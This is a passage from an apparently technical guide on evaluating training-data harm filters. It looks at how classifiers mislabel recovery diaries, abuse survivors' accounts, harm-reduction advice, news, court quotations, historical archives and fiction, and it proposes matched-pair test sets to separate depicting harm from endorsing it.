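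On that line, Gemini's precision fell from 93% to 67% between the two sets. The percentages for the new set imply that it contained only eight videos promoting eating disorders. Gemini found all eight and wrongly flagged four others. The earlier set contained many more such videos, so a few wrong flags had less effect on precision. The new set is probably closer to what a filter would process, because Gemini put only about 3% of the videos it labelled across the whole collection in this category. But eight videos is an even smaller sample than the 12 self-harm pages, and videos with short captions may be easier or harder to judge than a long diary.

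### First-person accounts of abortion and assault

Much larger collections exist for measuring false positives. *TWEDDIT* (Bandela, Parthasarathy and Garg, 2026) collects 5,000 Reddit stories, mostly about abortion, miscarriage and sexual violence. People wrote them on support forums to describe what had happened and ask for help. One woman says a pharmacist refused her the medicine she needed for a miscarriage. Another writer describes panicking after a coercive sexual encounter.

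The dataset's labels mark subjects that might distress a reader, such as pregnancy, abuse or mental health. Bandela and colleagues want to warn readers, not to stop people from telling their stories. The labels don't record stance, and one of them, "Sexual", covers both pornography and contraception. A harm filter trained on them would learn to remove the accounts that people come to the forums to share.

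The stories are more useful as a test. A filter for endorsement should pass nearly all of them, so the share it flags is a rough false positive rate. With 5,000 stories, the random error in that rate is at most about 1.4 percentage points. The developer should still read a sample of the flagged stories, since a few may encourage harm. The developer can also compare flag rates across subject labels. If a filter flags 2% of the stories labelled "Medical" and 25% of those labelled "Abuse", it is probably misclassifying victims' accounts of abuse as approval of it.

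Results on other kinds of writing are a poor guide to performance on these stories. A model trained to assign warnings to fan fiction had an F1 of 36.8% on them and a recall of 32.2%. The best model trained on the stories reached 76.3%. Both models only had to recognise subjects, which should be easier than judging stance. A scorer that does well on clinical pages or novels therefore needs a separate test on personal accounts.

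### The hard case of harm reduction

Harm reduction is advice that makes a risky activity less dangerous for people who are likely to do it anyway. For example, a leaflet for people who use opioids might include this advice: "Don't use alone. Start with a small amount. Keep naloxone within reach, and show a friend how to give it." Naloxone is a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. The leaflet gives usable detail and doesn't condemn drug use, but its purpose is to prevent deaths.

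Existing labels don't settle how to treat the leaflet. The taxonomy in *Towards Safer Pretraining* lists addiction rehabilitation resources as Topical and "instructional content for substance abuse" as Toxic. The leaflet gives instructions and isn't about rehabilitation. In the five-field scheme, its stance is "neither" and its usable detail is "partial". A rule against endorsement would pass it, but a rule against detail would flag it if the developer had listed drug use as a topic.

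The main argument for keeping such text is that people will ask models about drugs whether or not the models can explain how to reduce the risks. A model trained without text on the signs of an overdose may give a vague or wrong answer in an emergency. The token-filtered model's answer about botulism showed that filtering can cause gaps of this kind. A filter may also leave worse material behind. Stranisci and colleagues cite Gomes and Sultan (2024), who found that social media platforms removed harm-reduction posts while leaving drug marketing up. Training-data filters can miss drug marketing too, as they did with the cannabis advert.

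However, a leaflet reaches people who already use drugs, often through a service that knows them, while a model may repeat the same advice to a curious 14-year-old. Readers can also use details in ways the author never intended. A suicidal reader, for example, could learn from a safety warning which combination of drugs is dangerous. And anyone can call a page harm reduction. A forum that promotes anorexia might offer tips on "safe" fasting, and a scorer that relies on the label would let them through.

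The argument for keeping the text is stronger when the advice clearly lowers the risk of something people do anyway, as in the opioid leaflet. The information is also widely available from health services, so removing it from a corpus would do little to stop someone from misusing it. The argument is much weaker for starvation or suicide, where a "safer" method still leads to the harm. A developer can make this distinction by giving drug use, disordered eating and suicide methods separate entries in the topic list and applying the rule against detail only to the last two. Worries about young users are better handled when the model answers, because the system then has some information about the person asking.

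### A test set of matched pairs

The test can use closely matched pairs again, as for counter-speech.

| Subject | Should pass | Should be flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | A recovery diary that describes months of not eating | A page that glamorises starvation |
| Suicide, personal | A post by someone who has suicidal thoughts and wants help | A post that urges readers to end their lives |
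| Suicide, advice | A guide to warning signs for families | An essay that presents suicide as a sensible solution |
| Self-injury | A leaflet on treating wounds without judging the patient | A page that praises scars as proof of strength |
| Sex | A lesson on consent and contraception | An article that makes coercion seem normal |
| Assault | A survivor's account | An attacker's boast about the same kind of event |
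| Medicines | A reference page on overdose and its treatment | A post that recommends taking too much for fun |
| Fertility | An explanation of a standard treatment | An advert for a harmful "fertility cocktail" |

Neither text in the last pair contains alarming words. The clinicians in Balloli and colleagues' study judged 30% of the health claims in the videos inaccurate but only 16% harmful. Telling pregnant women that vegetables will make their babies smarter, for example, is wrong but doesn't hurt anyone. Annotators should therefore check what a false claim could lead a reader to do.

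Thirty pairs for each subject would give 240 harmful texts, enough to estimate overall recall to within about five percentage points, but recall for a single subject only to within about 13. As before, a pair should count as correct only if the scorer labels both texts correctly.

Real pages are better than invented ones, and clinicians should check the labels. Labelling is distressing work, which is why Park and colleagues kept their dataset small and Bandela and colleagues did the manual labelling themselves instead of hiring crowd workers. A developer can limit exposure by having a model pick candidate texts and giving each labeller only a few a day.

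Harm-reduction pages should form a separate group, and the developer's written policy should determine their expected results. Otherwise a change of policy would look like a change in the scorer's accuracy. For every failed pair, the developer can replace the most alarming word in the acceptable text with a milder synonym and score the text again. If the recovery diary passes once "starving" becomes "not eating", the word caused the failure.

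## Testing on news, court records and historical documents

A rebuttal usually contains some sign that its author disagrees, such as the word "hurtful" or "fake". News agencies and court reporters deliberately leave such signs out, so a scorer has to recognise a neutral account of harm without them. When a court record repeats a threat, the only clue that the threat is someone else's may be a verb such as "testified". Old documents also use unfamiliar language, and some of their authors did want to spread hatred.

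### Pages that only report harm

*Towards Safer Pretraining* calls a web page "reporting" if it describes a hateful or violent act, or repeats one party's hateful statement about another, without justifying it. The Microsoft team found that most of HarmFormer's false positives were reporting pages. The team's labelling prompt also mislabels such pages as harmful, and HarmFormer was trained on the prompt's labels. Both the prompt and HarmFormer do worse on hate and violence than on harmful text as a whole.

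| Scorer, on hate and violence | Compared with | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with GPT-4o | Specialists' labels | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| HarmFormer | The prompt's labels | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The specialists' test set has 43 pages that are Toxic for hate and violence and 59 that are Topical. The prompt therefore found about 26 of the Toxic pages and wrongly flagged about ten others. If all ten were Topical, it flagged 17% of the Topical pages, which document or analyse hatred. The team also attributes the low recall to reporting pages, which suggests that the prompt sometimes mistook hateful pages for neutral reports. HarmFormer's figures again measure only its agreement with the prompt.

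These errors matter more in a real corpus, where reports of hatred far outnumber hateful pages. The prompt labelled 3.5% of FineWeb pages Topical for hate and violence and 0.3% Toxic, a ratio of nearly 12 to 1, compared with 1.4 to 1 in the test set. At the error rates above, it would flag about 600 reports and analyses in every 100,000 FineWeb pages, along with about 180 hateful pages, giving a precision of about 24%. These estimates are rough, partly because the FineWeb shares come from the prompt's own labels.

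The ratio is only 6 to 1 in unfiltered Common Crawl. The team found more news and legal pages and fewer shopping pages in FineWeb and C4 than in Common Crawl, and attributes these differences to quality filters. A developer who runs a harm scorer after a quality filter can therefore expect more reporting pages than in raw web text.

### News about violence

Some scorers flag articles for covering violence, whether or not they endorse it. In *Advancing Content Moderation* (November 2024), AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation model on about 223,000 articles from the US news sections of five outlets, dated 2013 to 2023.

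| Outlet | Articles | Flagged as violence |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 16,750 | 48.9% |
| The Daily Beast | 14,400 | 47.8% |
| CNN | 30,600 | 38.2% |
| The Washington Times | 103,550 | 25.3% |
| Newsweek | 57,650 | 20.5% |

Whether these flags are errors depends on what the label is meant to cover. AlDahoul and colleagues describe the category as covering material that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". A report of a shooting fits that description, and the US sections include crime news, so many of the flags are probably correct topic labels. Nobody labelled the articles by hand, so the exact share of correct flags is unknown. The flags become errors if a developer treats them as signs of endorsement. Removing every flagged article would delete more than a third of CNN's US coverage.

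The results for "hate" are more ambiguous. OpenAI's moderation model applied this label to 0.04% of the Newsweek articles, while GPT-4o-mini applied it to 18%. Newsweek is unlikely to have expressed hatred in 18% of these articles, but it did cover hate crimes, extremism and discrimination. The prompt for GPT-4o-mini listed the categories without defining them, so "hate" could have meant an article that expresses hatred or an article about it.

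Llama Guard 3 classified 99% of the Newsweek articles as normal. AlDahoul and colleagues treat this as a failure and suggest that the model was trained on too few articles. But a model that accurately detects endorsement of harm would give nearly the same result, and so would one that detects nothing. To tell these two models apart, a developer has to add articles that praise violence and check whether the scorer flags them.

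### Commercial ratings of news articles

Advertisers already pay brand-safety services to rate news and other web pages by topic so that, for example, an airline's advert doesn't appear beside a report of a plane crash. Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, compared three of these services: DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and Oracle. They collected 4,352 articles from 51 news sites and found ratings for 3,219 of them. Of these rated articles, 44% were rated unsafe by at least one service. The share was 52% on general news sites and 33% on sites that specialise in a subject such as business.

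| Service | Categories | Articles rated | Rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 10 | 1,053 | 22% |
| DoubleVerify | 17 | 1,261 | About 35% |
| IAS | 29 | 1,666 | 54% |

The categories include crime, terrorism, drugs, death and injury, and hate speech. The services mostly rated different articles, so the last column does not compare them directly. To compare them, Smith and colleagues used the articles that more than one service had rated. The services disagreed on 23% of the 583 articles rated by exactly two of them. At least one service differed from the others on 42% of the 89 articles rated by all three, which were all from Forbes. Krippendorff's alpha for those 89 articles was only 0.35.

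A service with 29 categories has more reasons to call an article unsafe, which explains some of the disagreement. But the services also disagreed about categories they share. When at least one service had flagged an article for a shared category, the ratings conflicted 63% of the time. For death and injury, Oracle and DoubleVerify conflicted on 57% of such articles. For hate speech, Oracle and IAS conflicted on 87% (27 of 31). The rate may be higher for hate speech because the label could mean that an article contains hatred or that it reports on it, while an article either mentions a death or doesn't. The samples are too small to confirm this.

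Smith and colleagues had no correct labels to compare the ratings with, so they measured inconsistency rather than accuracy. Some ratings were still obviously wrong. IAS rated an article about a Samsung phone update high risk for drugs. Oracle flagged a New Yorker article about Black identity for crime. DoubleVerify did not flag an article for death and injury even though it reported that exploding pagers had killed 9 people and injured 2,750.

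For 11 of its categories, IAS can record whether the unsafe material relates to news, entertainment or video games. An advertiser could use this to accept news about terrorism but avoid games about it. This feature is worth copying, and the genre field in the five-field scheme would let a developer make the same distinction.

### Quotation in court records

Court records quote hateful language too, often at greater length than news articles do. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) collects about 256 gigabytes of English-language legal and administrative text from 35 sources. Professional rules in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom forbid judges and lawyers to use overtly biased language, so slurs in modern court documents are mostly quotations, for example from the evidence in a discrimination case. The collection also includes transcripts from legislatures,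 where a slur may be the speaker's own because those rules don't apply to politicians.

Henderson and colleagues ran four filters, all now old, on sentences from three US Supreme Court decisions. In *Hunter v. Erickson*, the Court struck down a rule that made it harder for a city to pass laws against housing discrimination. In *Loving v. Virginia*, it struck down a ban on interracial marriage. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, it ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens. A higher score means the filter rated the sentence as more toxic.

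| Case | What the sentence does | Profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter* (1969) | Says that the majority needs no protection from discrimination | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| *Loving* (1967) | Quotes the law against interracial marriage | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Dred Scott* (1857) | Denies citizenship to descendants of enslaved Africans | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

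All four filters scored the sentence from *Loving*, which quotes a law that the Court was striking down, higher than the sentence from *Dred Scott*, which denies citizenship. For each filter, any threshold low enough to flag the *Dred Scott* sentence also flags the one from *Loving*.

Three sentences are too few to estimate an error rate, but a similar pattern appears across many more cases. In civil rights cases, the share of sentences that the filters flagged as toxic rose sharply between 1950 and 1970, when legal segregation ended. Henderson and colleagues think many of these decisions quoted racist laws before striking them down. A filter that flags these quotations could remove much of the legal record of how segregation ended.

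Adding context can lower a sentence's score even when the context doesn't make the sentence less toxic. The researchers took the 5,000 sentences that ToxiGen had rated most toxic and added the two sentences before and after each one. The scores fell by an average of about 56 percentage points. Some of the sentences were quotations that deserved lower scores, but others were toxic under any definition, and their scores probably fell because the extra text diluted them. A developer can check for dilution by scoring each sentence once with its real neighbours and once with four sentences from an unrelated contract. If the score falls equally in both cases, the filter isn't using the context to interpret the sentence.

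Henderson and colleagues suggest that developers adopt the courts' practice as a minimum standard, which means removing slurs that authors use themselves and keeping those they quote. They are less sure about long quotations. Some models of the time could read only 512 tokens at once, and if a quoted speech filled most of that space, a model would learn from it as if it were not a quotation. Newer models can read much more, but a trial exhibit can still run to many pages, with only a line at the start to identify it.

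### Old documents and web-trained classifiers

The archaic wording of *Dred Scott* may be one reason the filters gave it low scores, but in other old texts, unfamiliar language raises the score. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) ran a toxicity classifier designed for modern web text on a sample of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain books and periodicals mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. They then examined the passages that scored closest to the maximum of 1.

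| Passage | Score | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper report of a man who killed his mother | 0.99 | Violent words |
| Bible verses about tithes and forbidden food | 0.99 | Archaic language |
| Inscriptions on French church bells | 0.97 | Capital letters, garbled characters and a foreign language |

The garbled characters come from optical character recognition software, which turns scanned pages into text and often misreads accents, worn type and old typefaces. Changes in a word's meaning also cause errors, especially for word lists. In one set of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found that "bitch" always referred to a female dog or other animal.

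They picked these passages to illustrate the problem and don't give an overall error rate. But each error matters more than it would on the web, because libraries have digitised only a limited amount of public-domain text and a developer can't easily replace what a filter wrongly removes.

### Celadon, a classifier for historical text

Arnett and colleagues therefore built Celadon, a small classifier for this kind of material. It scores each passage on five dimensions: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. Each score runs from 0 to 3, and the scale measures stance more directly than the general-audience rubric of Maini and colleagues does:

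- **0:** mentions stereotypes or violence objectively.
- **1:** implies a prejudice or hints at violence.
- **2:** clearly expresses prejudice but does not try to spread it.
- **3:** promotes hatred or calls for violence.

The annotators ignored slurs so that the scores would not depend on a few words. They labelled only 15 passages by hand. The researchers used these to refine a prompt for Llama 3.1, which labelled two million passages in nine languages. They trained Celadon on about 640,000 of those passages. On one modern GPU, Celadon labels 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, compared with 205 minutes for Llama.

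On 133,000 passages that were not in its training data, Celadon's scores matched Llama's 80% of the time for violence and 98.5% of the time for disability. About 98% of the training passages scored 0 for disability, so a classifier that always gave a score of 0 would probably do almost as well. With a correction for such imbalances, Celadon's accuracy was between 70% and 75% on all five dimensions. Nobody compared its scores with human labels on a large sample.

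Llama's labels are imperfect because the model reacted to almost any description of a violent event. Even the human annotators sometimes scored the topic instead of the stance. In one old newspaper passage, which reads like court testimony, a woman describes how her household found a child lying in the yard. The annotators noted that the passage does not promote or incite violence, so by their own definitions it should have scored 0, but they gave it 1 for violence because it depicts a child dying.

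Adding the five scores together causes a different problem. Arnett and colleagues treat a total of 7 or more as toxic and a total of 4 to 6 as mild. A text that calls for violence against one ethnic group could score 3 for race, 3 for violence and 0 for everything else, and its total of 6 would count as mild. A text that clearly expresses prejudice on four dimensions, without promoting any of it, would total 8 and count as toxic. The researchers deliberately kept the thresholds lenient to protect scarce historical text. A developer who wants to find endorsement could keep these thresholds but also send every text that scores 3 on any dimension for a second check.

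### Propaganda in an archive

Suppose a newspaper in the Orlans' valley printed an editorial in 1887 urging its readers to drive the "mudfeet" out, and a modern historian quotes it in a book about the period. The book documents past hatred, and the hateful words in it come from a quoted source. The editorial itself is still propaganda despite its age, because its author wanted the Orlans gone and hoped that readers would act.

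A library may later scan the newspaper and put it online with a neutral catalogue entry, such as "Valley Herald, 4 March 1887, page 2". A labeller who sees that web page could reasonably treat the library as the author and the editorial as a quotation. But a corpus built from the text of the scans may not include the catalogue entry, in which case the document is only an editorial that endorses expulsion. Labellers should therefore judge each document in the form the model will receive.

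Arnett and colleagues hand-labelled a passage from a historical US newspaper whose writer predicts that a Black politician will not get the seat in Congress that he is contesting, and uses a slur for Black officials. The annotators gave it 3 for racial bias because it "discusses systems that will prevent the Black candidate from taking office". A history of voting rights also discusses such systems, so this reason doesn't distinguish it from the newspaper passage. The writer's own language is better evidence of stance, but the annotators had agreed to ignore slurs. For historical text, it makes more sense to note who uses a slur and how than to ignore it.

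A developer can test a scorer on this distinction by presenting the same editorial in three forms:

| Form | Result for a filter that targets endorsement |
|---|---|
| Plain text of the editorial | Flag |
| Editorial with the library's catalogue entry | Depends on the developer's written policy |
| Editorial quoted in a historian's chapter | Pass |

When a historical document is scored wrongly, scoring a corrected copy with modern spelling shows whether the error comes from scanning mistakes and old language or from a failure to recognise who is speaking. A developer may decide to keep editorials labelled "endorses" if they want a model to know how those editorials argued.

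### Evidence of atrocities

Social media companies have already run automated filters on records of violence at a very large scale. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020) describes how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube removed photos, videos and posts that could serve as evidence of war crimes. The organisation checked 5,396 items cited in its own reports and found that 619 (11%) were no longer available. The Syrian Archive, a project that preserves such material, could no longer find 21% of its 1.7 million YouTube videos online. Both figures include items that users deleted or made private, so the share removed by the platforms must be lower.

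In the first three months of 2020, automated systems flagged 93% of the videos that YouTube took down and 99% of the graphic violence that Facebook took down. Users appealed against 479,700 of Facebook's removals for graphic violence, and the company restored 119,500 items, about a quarter. That share is not the error rate for all removals, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal.

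Perpetrators post some of the most valuable evidence themselves. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, based largely on seven videos of killings, some of which his own unit had posted. Members of Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and Gambia's lawyers later cited officials' posts as evidence of genocidal intent. A filter for endorsement should flag posts that incite violence, even though they are also evidence. Human Rights Watch accepts that platforms should remove incitement quickly, but wants an independent organisation to preserve what they take down.

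The comparison with training data is only partial. Much of this material is video, and platforms control what the public can see, whereas a developer who drops a page from a corpus leaves the original online. But if the filter removes most accounts of a massacre, the model may have little information about it. To check for this, a developer can collect witness statements, court judgments and news reports about several well-documented atrocities and count how many pass the filter. The developer should group posts by perpetrators separately, because a filter for endorsement should flag those that praise or incite the violence.

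## Testing on fiction and role-play

The narrator and characters of a novel don't necessarily speak for the author. Court reporters identify who made a threat, but a novelist can let a murderer narrate an entire book without comment. A novel may describe a massacre more graphically than any newspaper would, and the only sign that the author condemns it may be what happens to the killers 20 chapters later.

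*Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) draws on the literary theorist James Phelan, who distinguishes two levels of intention in a story. Characters pursue their own ends, while readers remain aware that an author invented them for some purpose. A stance label describes the author's purpose, but most of the words on any page express what the characters or narrator want, so a scorer has to infer the author's purpose from how the story portrays them.

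### Warning labels in fan fiction

Fan fiction consists of stories that amateurs write about characters from existing books, films and games. Many authors label their stories, which makes the genre convenient for research. Archive of Our Own, a large fan fiction website, encourages authors to warn readers if a story contains graphic violence, rape, the death of a major character or sexual activity by characters under 18.

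Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022), in *Trigger Warnings*, used the violence warning to train two classifiers. They downloaded 7.9 million works, of which 571,525 carried the warning, and picked stories whose other tags marked them as clearly violent or clearly nonviolent. One classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), an older method, which used the words and word pairs from the whole story. The other was BERT, which could process only 512 tokens of each story, while the stories averaged 8,000 to 10,500.

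| Collection | Violent stories to others | F1, SVM | F1, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 to 3 | 0.798 | 0.737 |
| Small | 1 to 4 | 0.676 | 0.585 |
| Large | 2 to 3 | 0.780 | 0.776 |
| Large | 1 to 4 | 0.686 | 0.635 |

The SVM did better in all four tests, probably because it used the whole story. Both classifiers did worse when violent stories were rarer. In the small collection with one violent story in five, the SVM found 75% of the violent stories and wrongly flagged about 12% of the others. Only 7.3% of the works on the website carry the warning, so at the same error rates, precision over the whole site would be about 34%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the researchers left out borderline stories.

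An author's warning covers a whole story and doesn't show which passages call for it. In *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024) therefore labelled 4,135 five-sentence passages. They used keywords to find the passages for eight warnings: violence, death, war, abduction, racism, homophobia, misogyny and ableism. Three annotators read each passage and decided whether it needed the corresponding warning.

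Agreement was low, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.35. At least one annotator wanted a warning on 1,901 passages, but all three wanted one on only 353 of these. Annotators disagreed most about mild or implied harm and about unfamiliar settings, such as fantasy worlds full of the undead.

The researchers tested 11 classifiers, including GPT-4, on sets where guessing would be right half the time. Most averaged 60% to 70% accuracy, and the best model for each warning usually reached 70% to 80%. All of these models are now old, but two of their weaknesses are still worth testing for:

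- **Background mentions.** Every model got some passages wrong that mention a subject only in passing. In one, a character predicts that trade sanctions will lead to racism against Chinese workers in space colonies. No annotator thought it needed a warning for racism.
- **Dependence on slurs.** The researchers trained some models on passages found with one half of each keyword list and tested them on passages found with the other half. For discrimination, the first half contained many slurs and the second had more general concepts. The specially trained models then did barely better than chance on discrimination.

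Even a perfect warning classifier would be a poor detector of endorsement, because a content warning marks depiction. Wiegmann and colleagues asked annotators to imagine being a reader who had suffered from the subject and wanted a warning. Such a reader may want the same warning on a novel that mourns a massacre and one that celebrates it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 violent novels glorify violence. A perfect warning classifier would flag all 1,000, so its precision for endorsement would be 2%. It would also miss a novel that argues for ethnic expulsion without showing any violence.

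A developer can still use stories with a violence warning to estimate how often an endorsement filter wrongly flags depiction, just as they can with the Reddit stories about abortion and assault.

### How books and scripts score

Toxicity classifiers give books high scores. In 2020, *RealToxicityPrompts* used Perspective to score 100,000 random sentences from BookCorpus, a collection of novels used to train early language models, and reported high levels of toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compared the sources in the Pile and found that books had the highest toxicity scores and well above average scores for profanity and sexual content. Books also scored highly on a classifier that rates the quality of writing. If a developer runs both a quality filter and a toxicity filter, the toxicity filter may therefore remove books that the quality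 filter favours.

Longpre and colleagues attribute the toxicity scores to strong language and erotic subjects. Arnett and colleagues found that the web-trained classifier they tested on old books and newspapers overreacted to the much milder words "fear" and "army". When they tried several language models as annotators, all were more sensitive to violence than to any kind of prejudice, which is a particular problem for war novels and thrillers.

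Length also matters. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) ran OpenAI's moderation model on 81 real scripts from popular television series. The model flagged 69% of them, mostly for violence. It flagged half of the scripts rated TV-PG, which marks a programme as unsuitable only for younger children. But it flagged 19% of the scripts that GPT-3.5 wrote from episode summaries for the same series.

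Length alone could explain why the moderation model flagged real television scripts more often than scripts generated by GPT-3.5. The real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while the generated ones averaged only 576 in a pilot test. If each 576-word stretch of a real script had an independent 19% chance of triggering a flag, and one flag was enough, the model would flag about 98% of real scripts, which is more than it actually did. To compare two kinds of fiction fairly, a developer should score excerpts of equal length.

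Genre also affected the results. Among the GPT-3.5 scripts, crime, horror, fantasy and animation were more likely to be flagged, and mysteries were less likely. Animation had high scores for harassment, which makes sense for series such as *South Park*, whose characters constantly insult each other. Newer systems may flag less. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found lower flagging rates for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, but covered social issues rather than fiction.

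### Role-play and games

In role-play, a user and a language model each speak as a character, often with no narrator to comment on what the characters do. Such text is common in chat logs. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined more than 500,000 English ChatGPT conversations from a public dataset and found that over a third involved fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica.

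A small number of heavy users produced much of this fiction. One user made more than 30 similar requests for a story about a time-travelling news editor. If a scorer wrongly flags one version of that story, it will probably wrongly flag most of the others. Developers who test on chat logs should therefore limit the number of conversations from each user, because one person's repeated requests could distort the error rate.

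*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that groups conversations by subject, which Anthropic used to find errors in its own safety classifiers, including errors on role-play. A language model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The classifiers often flagged harmless conversations about the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy role-playing game. This is probably because these conversations are full of words such as "attack" and "damage", although nobody in them is hurting anyone.

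The same comparison suggested that the classifiers missed some fiction that Anthropic wanted to catch. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an "uncensored novel" with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Anthropic's rules prohibit sexually explicit content regardless of the author's stance. A developer who wanted to flag only endorsement would need to check whether the unflagged stories endorsed harm before counting them as misses.

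Some characters are meant to be unpleasant. *Beyond Her* (2026), which studies role-play with AI companions, labels both the role a character plays and the risks in the dialogue. One type of role is confrontational, and its typical signs include provocation and dominance. A character who plays this role well may also fit the study's definition of harassment, which is based on OpenAI's moderation categories. A developer who records the role separately can immediately see whether rivals and villains have a high flag rate.

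Rules written for a role-play product can be too strict for training data. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models keep to a written role, includes a specification for a villain. The villain may be menacing, but a fictional ideology that mirrors real hatred of an ethnic or religious group counts as a clear breach. Captain Rusk's call to drive out the Orlans (C) would probably break this rule, even though the Orlans are invented. The rule is reasonable for a game that anyone can join, but applying it to a training corpus could remove many novels about persecution.

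The villains in a test set should come from human writers. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that language models with strong safety training portrayed villains poorly and often replaced subtle manipulation with open aggression. A scorer could do well on such characters and still miss a villain who is charming and persuasive.

### What a model may lose without novels

Roland and So's experiment gives some idea of what a model might lose if a developer removed all fiction to avoid sorting the good from the bad. They trained two versions of BERT on two billion words each. One was trained only on Wikipedia, while a quarter of the other's training text came from novels. They then tested how well each model predicted hidden words in texts that were in neither training set.

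| Test text | Wikipedia only | Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 65% | 63% |
| Novels | 54% | 66% |

As expected, training on novels helps a model predict novels. But the model trained on both novels and Wikipedia was also better at predicting certain words in Wikipedia articles, including "you", "her", "know", "want" and "could". Roland and So conclude that novels teach a model to keep track of people and what they believe and intend.

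They also searched unseen novels for the passages where this training had helped most and took the top one from each of 50 authors. Every passage had more than one character, and nearly all came from a turning point or climax. The scenes included physical violence, sex and romantic first meetings. A harm filter could easily remove some of the scenes from which a model learns most about how people interact. However, the experiment used a small model with a 2018 design and didn't test whether better word prediction leads to better social reasoning.

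Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the Pile, leaving out one source at a time, and measured their performance on practical tasks. Without books, which made up about 7% of the data, average performance on question answering fell by 2.7%. The model also generated 6.2% less toxic text but became 1.3% worse at recognising toxicity. The books were of all kinds, so fiction may account for only part of these results.

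In the Norwegian experiment reported in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) further trained a seven-billion-parameter model on different collections of text. Adding books and newspapers generally improved its results, but adding fiction alone seemed to make them worse. The 28 tasks covered skills such as translation, summarising and factual knowledge, but none tested whether the model could write a story or follow a character's motives.

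*The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) argues that those neglected skills are the reason to keep novels. Many other kinds of text report an outcome, while a novel often shows how people reached it, with each character knowing only part of what the others think. This argument is plausible, but it isn't a measurement. A developer who wants to know how removing fiction affects a model should include tests of dialogue and social reasoning, because scores on a factual benchmark could rise even if those skills got worse.

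### One scene in two novels

The scene in which Captain Rusk calls for the Orlans' expulsion could belong to either of two invented novels.

In *Ilse's Testimony*, Ilse thinks of her grandmother, who was an Orlan. Later in the chapter, Ilse packs food for the families Rusk wants to expel. His men burn the farms anyway, and the book ends with Ilse giving evidence at his trial.

In *A Valley of Our Own*, an Orlan has murdered the grandmother. Ilse spends the rest of the chapter wondering whether Rusk is going too far. She later becomes ashamed of her doubts and joins him, and the book ends with a joyful harvest festival in a valley without Orlans.

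The scene itself is word for word the same in both. The right label depends on how much of the book the scorer reads:

| Scoring unit | *Ilse's Testimony* | *A Valley of Our Own* |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chapter | Probably opposes | Unclear |
| Whole book | Opposes | Endorses |

Reading the chapter helps with one novel but not with *A Valley of Our Own*, because a reader needs the whole book to see that it presents the expulsion as a happy ending.

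Scoring a whole book requires more than adding up sentence scores. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of several corpora, counted a document as toxic if a classifier flagged any sentence in it. This is the maximum rule again, which tends to flag long documents by mistake. It would probably flag both novels about Ilse because of Rusk's line.

A large language model could read the entire book instead. The 117,319 works of fiction in the Norwegian experiment averaged about 45,000 words, or nearly 60,000 tokens. Many current models can process that much text at once, but they may still overlook a decisive paragraph. A developer could have the model take notes on each chapter, recording who expresses hateful ideas, how the narrator describes those people and what happens to them. The developer could then ask the model to identify the book's stance from the notes and the full text of the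 flagged scenes.

The scorer may treat Rusk as the villain only because officers who talk like him usually are. To test for this, the developer can write a new ending for *Ilse's Testimony* in which the court acquits Rusk, the crowd cheers and Ilse admits that he was right. If the scorer still outputs "opposes" with the same confidence, it probably isn't using the ending.

Some websites publish a novel one chapter per page, and a crawl may collect only a few of the pages. If a corpus has only the chapter of *A Valley of Our Own* with Rusk's speech, the correct label is "unclear", even if the labeller knows how the book ends.

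### Contested cases

#### Propaganda novels

A developer who removes documents that endorse harm has a good reason to flag *A Valley of Our Own*. Its author built the plot to make expulsion look right, and giving the hateful lines to characters doesn't change that. But a happy ending for the persecutors is, by itself, weak evidence of endorsement. A bleak novel might end with Rusk in power to show how such men win, and a satire might let him narrate his own triumph so that readers see through him.

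Requiring several signs to agree is safer. The scorer could check whether the narrator supports the expulsion, whether any Orlan appears as a full person, and whether the book treats the harm to Orlans as a loss. A test set should include the propaganda novel, the bleak one and the satire. If a scorer flags all three, it is probably judging them by who wins. Some readers will take the satire literally, so its label should come from several people who have read the whole book.

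#### Sexual violence written to arouse

The rape warning on Archive of Our Own covers both a story about a survivor's recovery and erotica about coercion. Few people would want a filter to remove the recovery story, but opinions differ on the erotica. Some argue that a fantasy isn't a recommendation, and that adults who choose a clearly labelled story know the difference. Others argue that the story presents coercion as desirable, whatever its author believes about real life, and that a model may repeat that idea to someone who hasn't asked for fiction.

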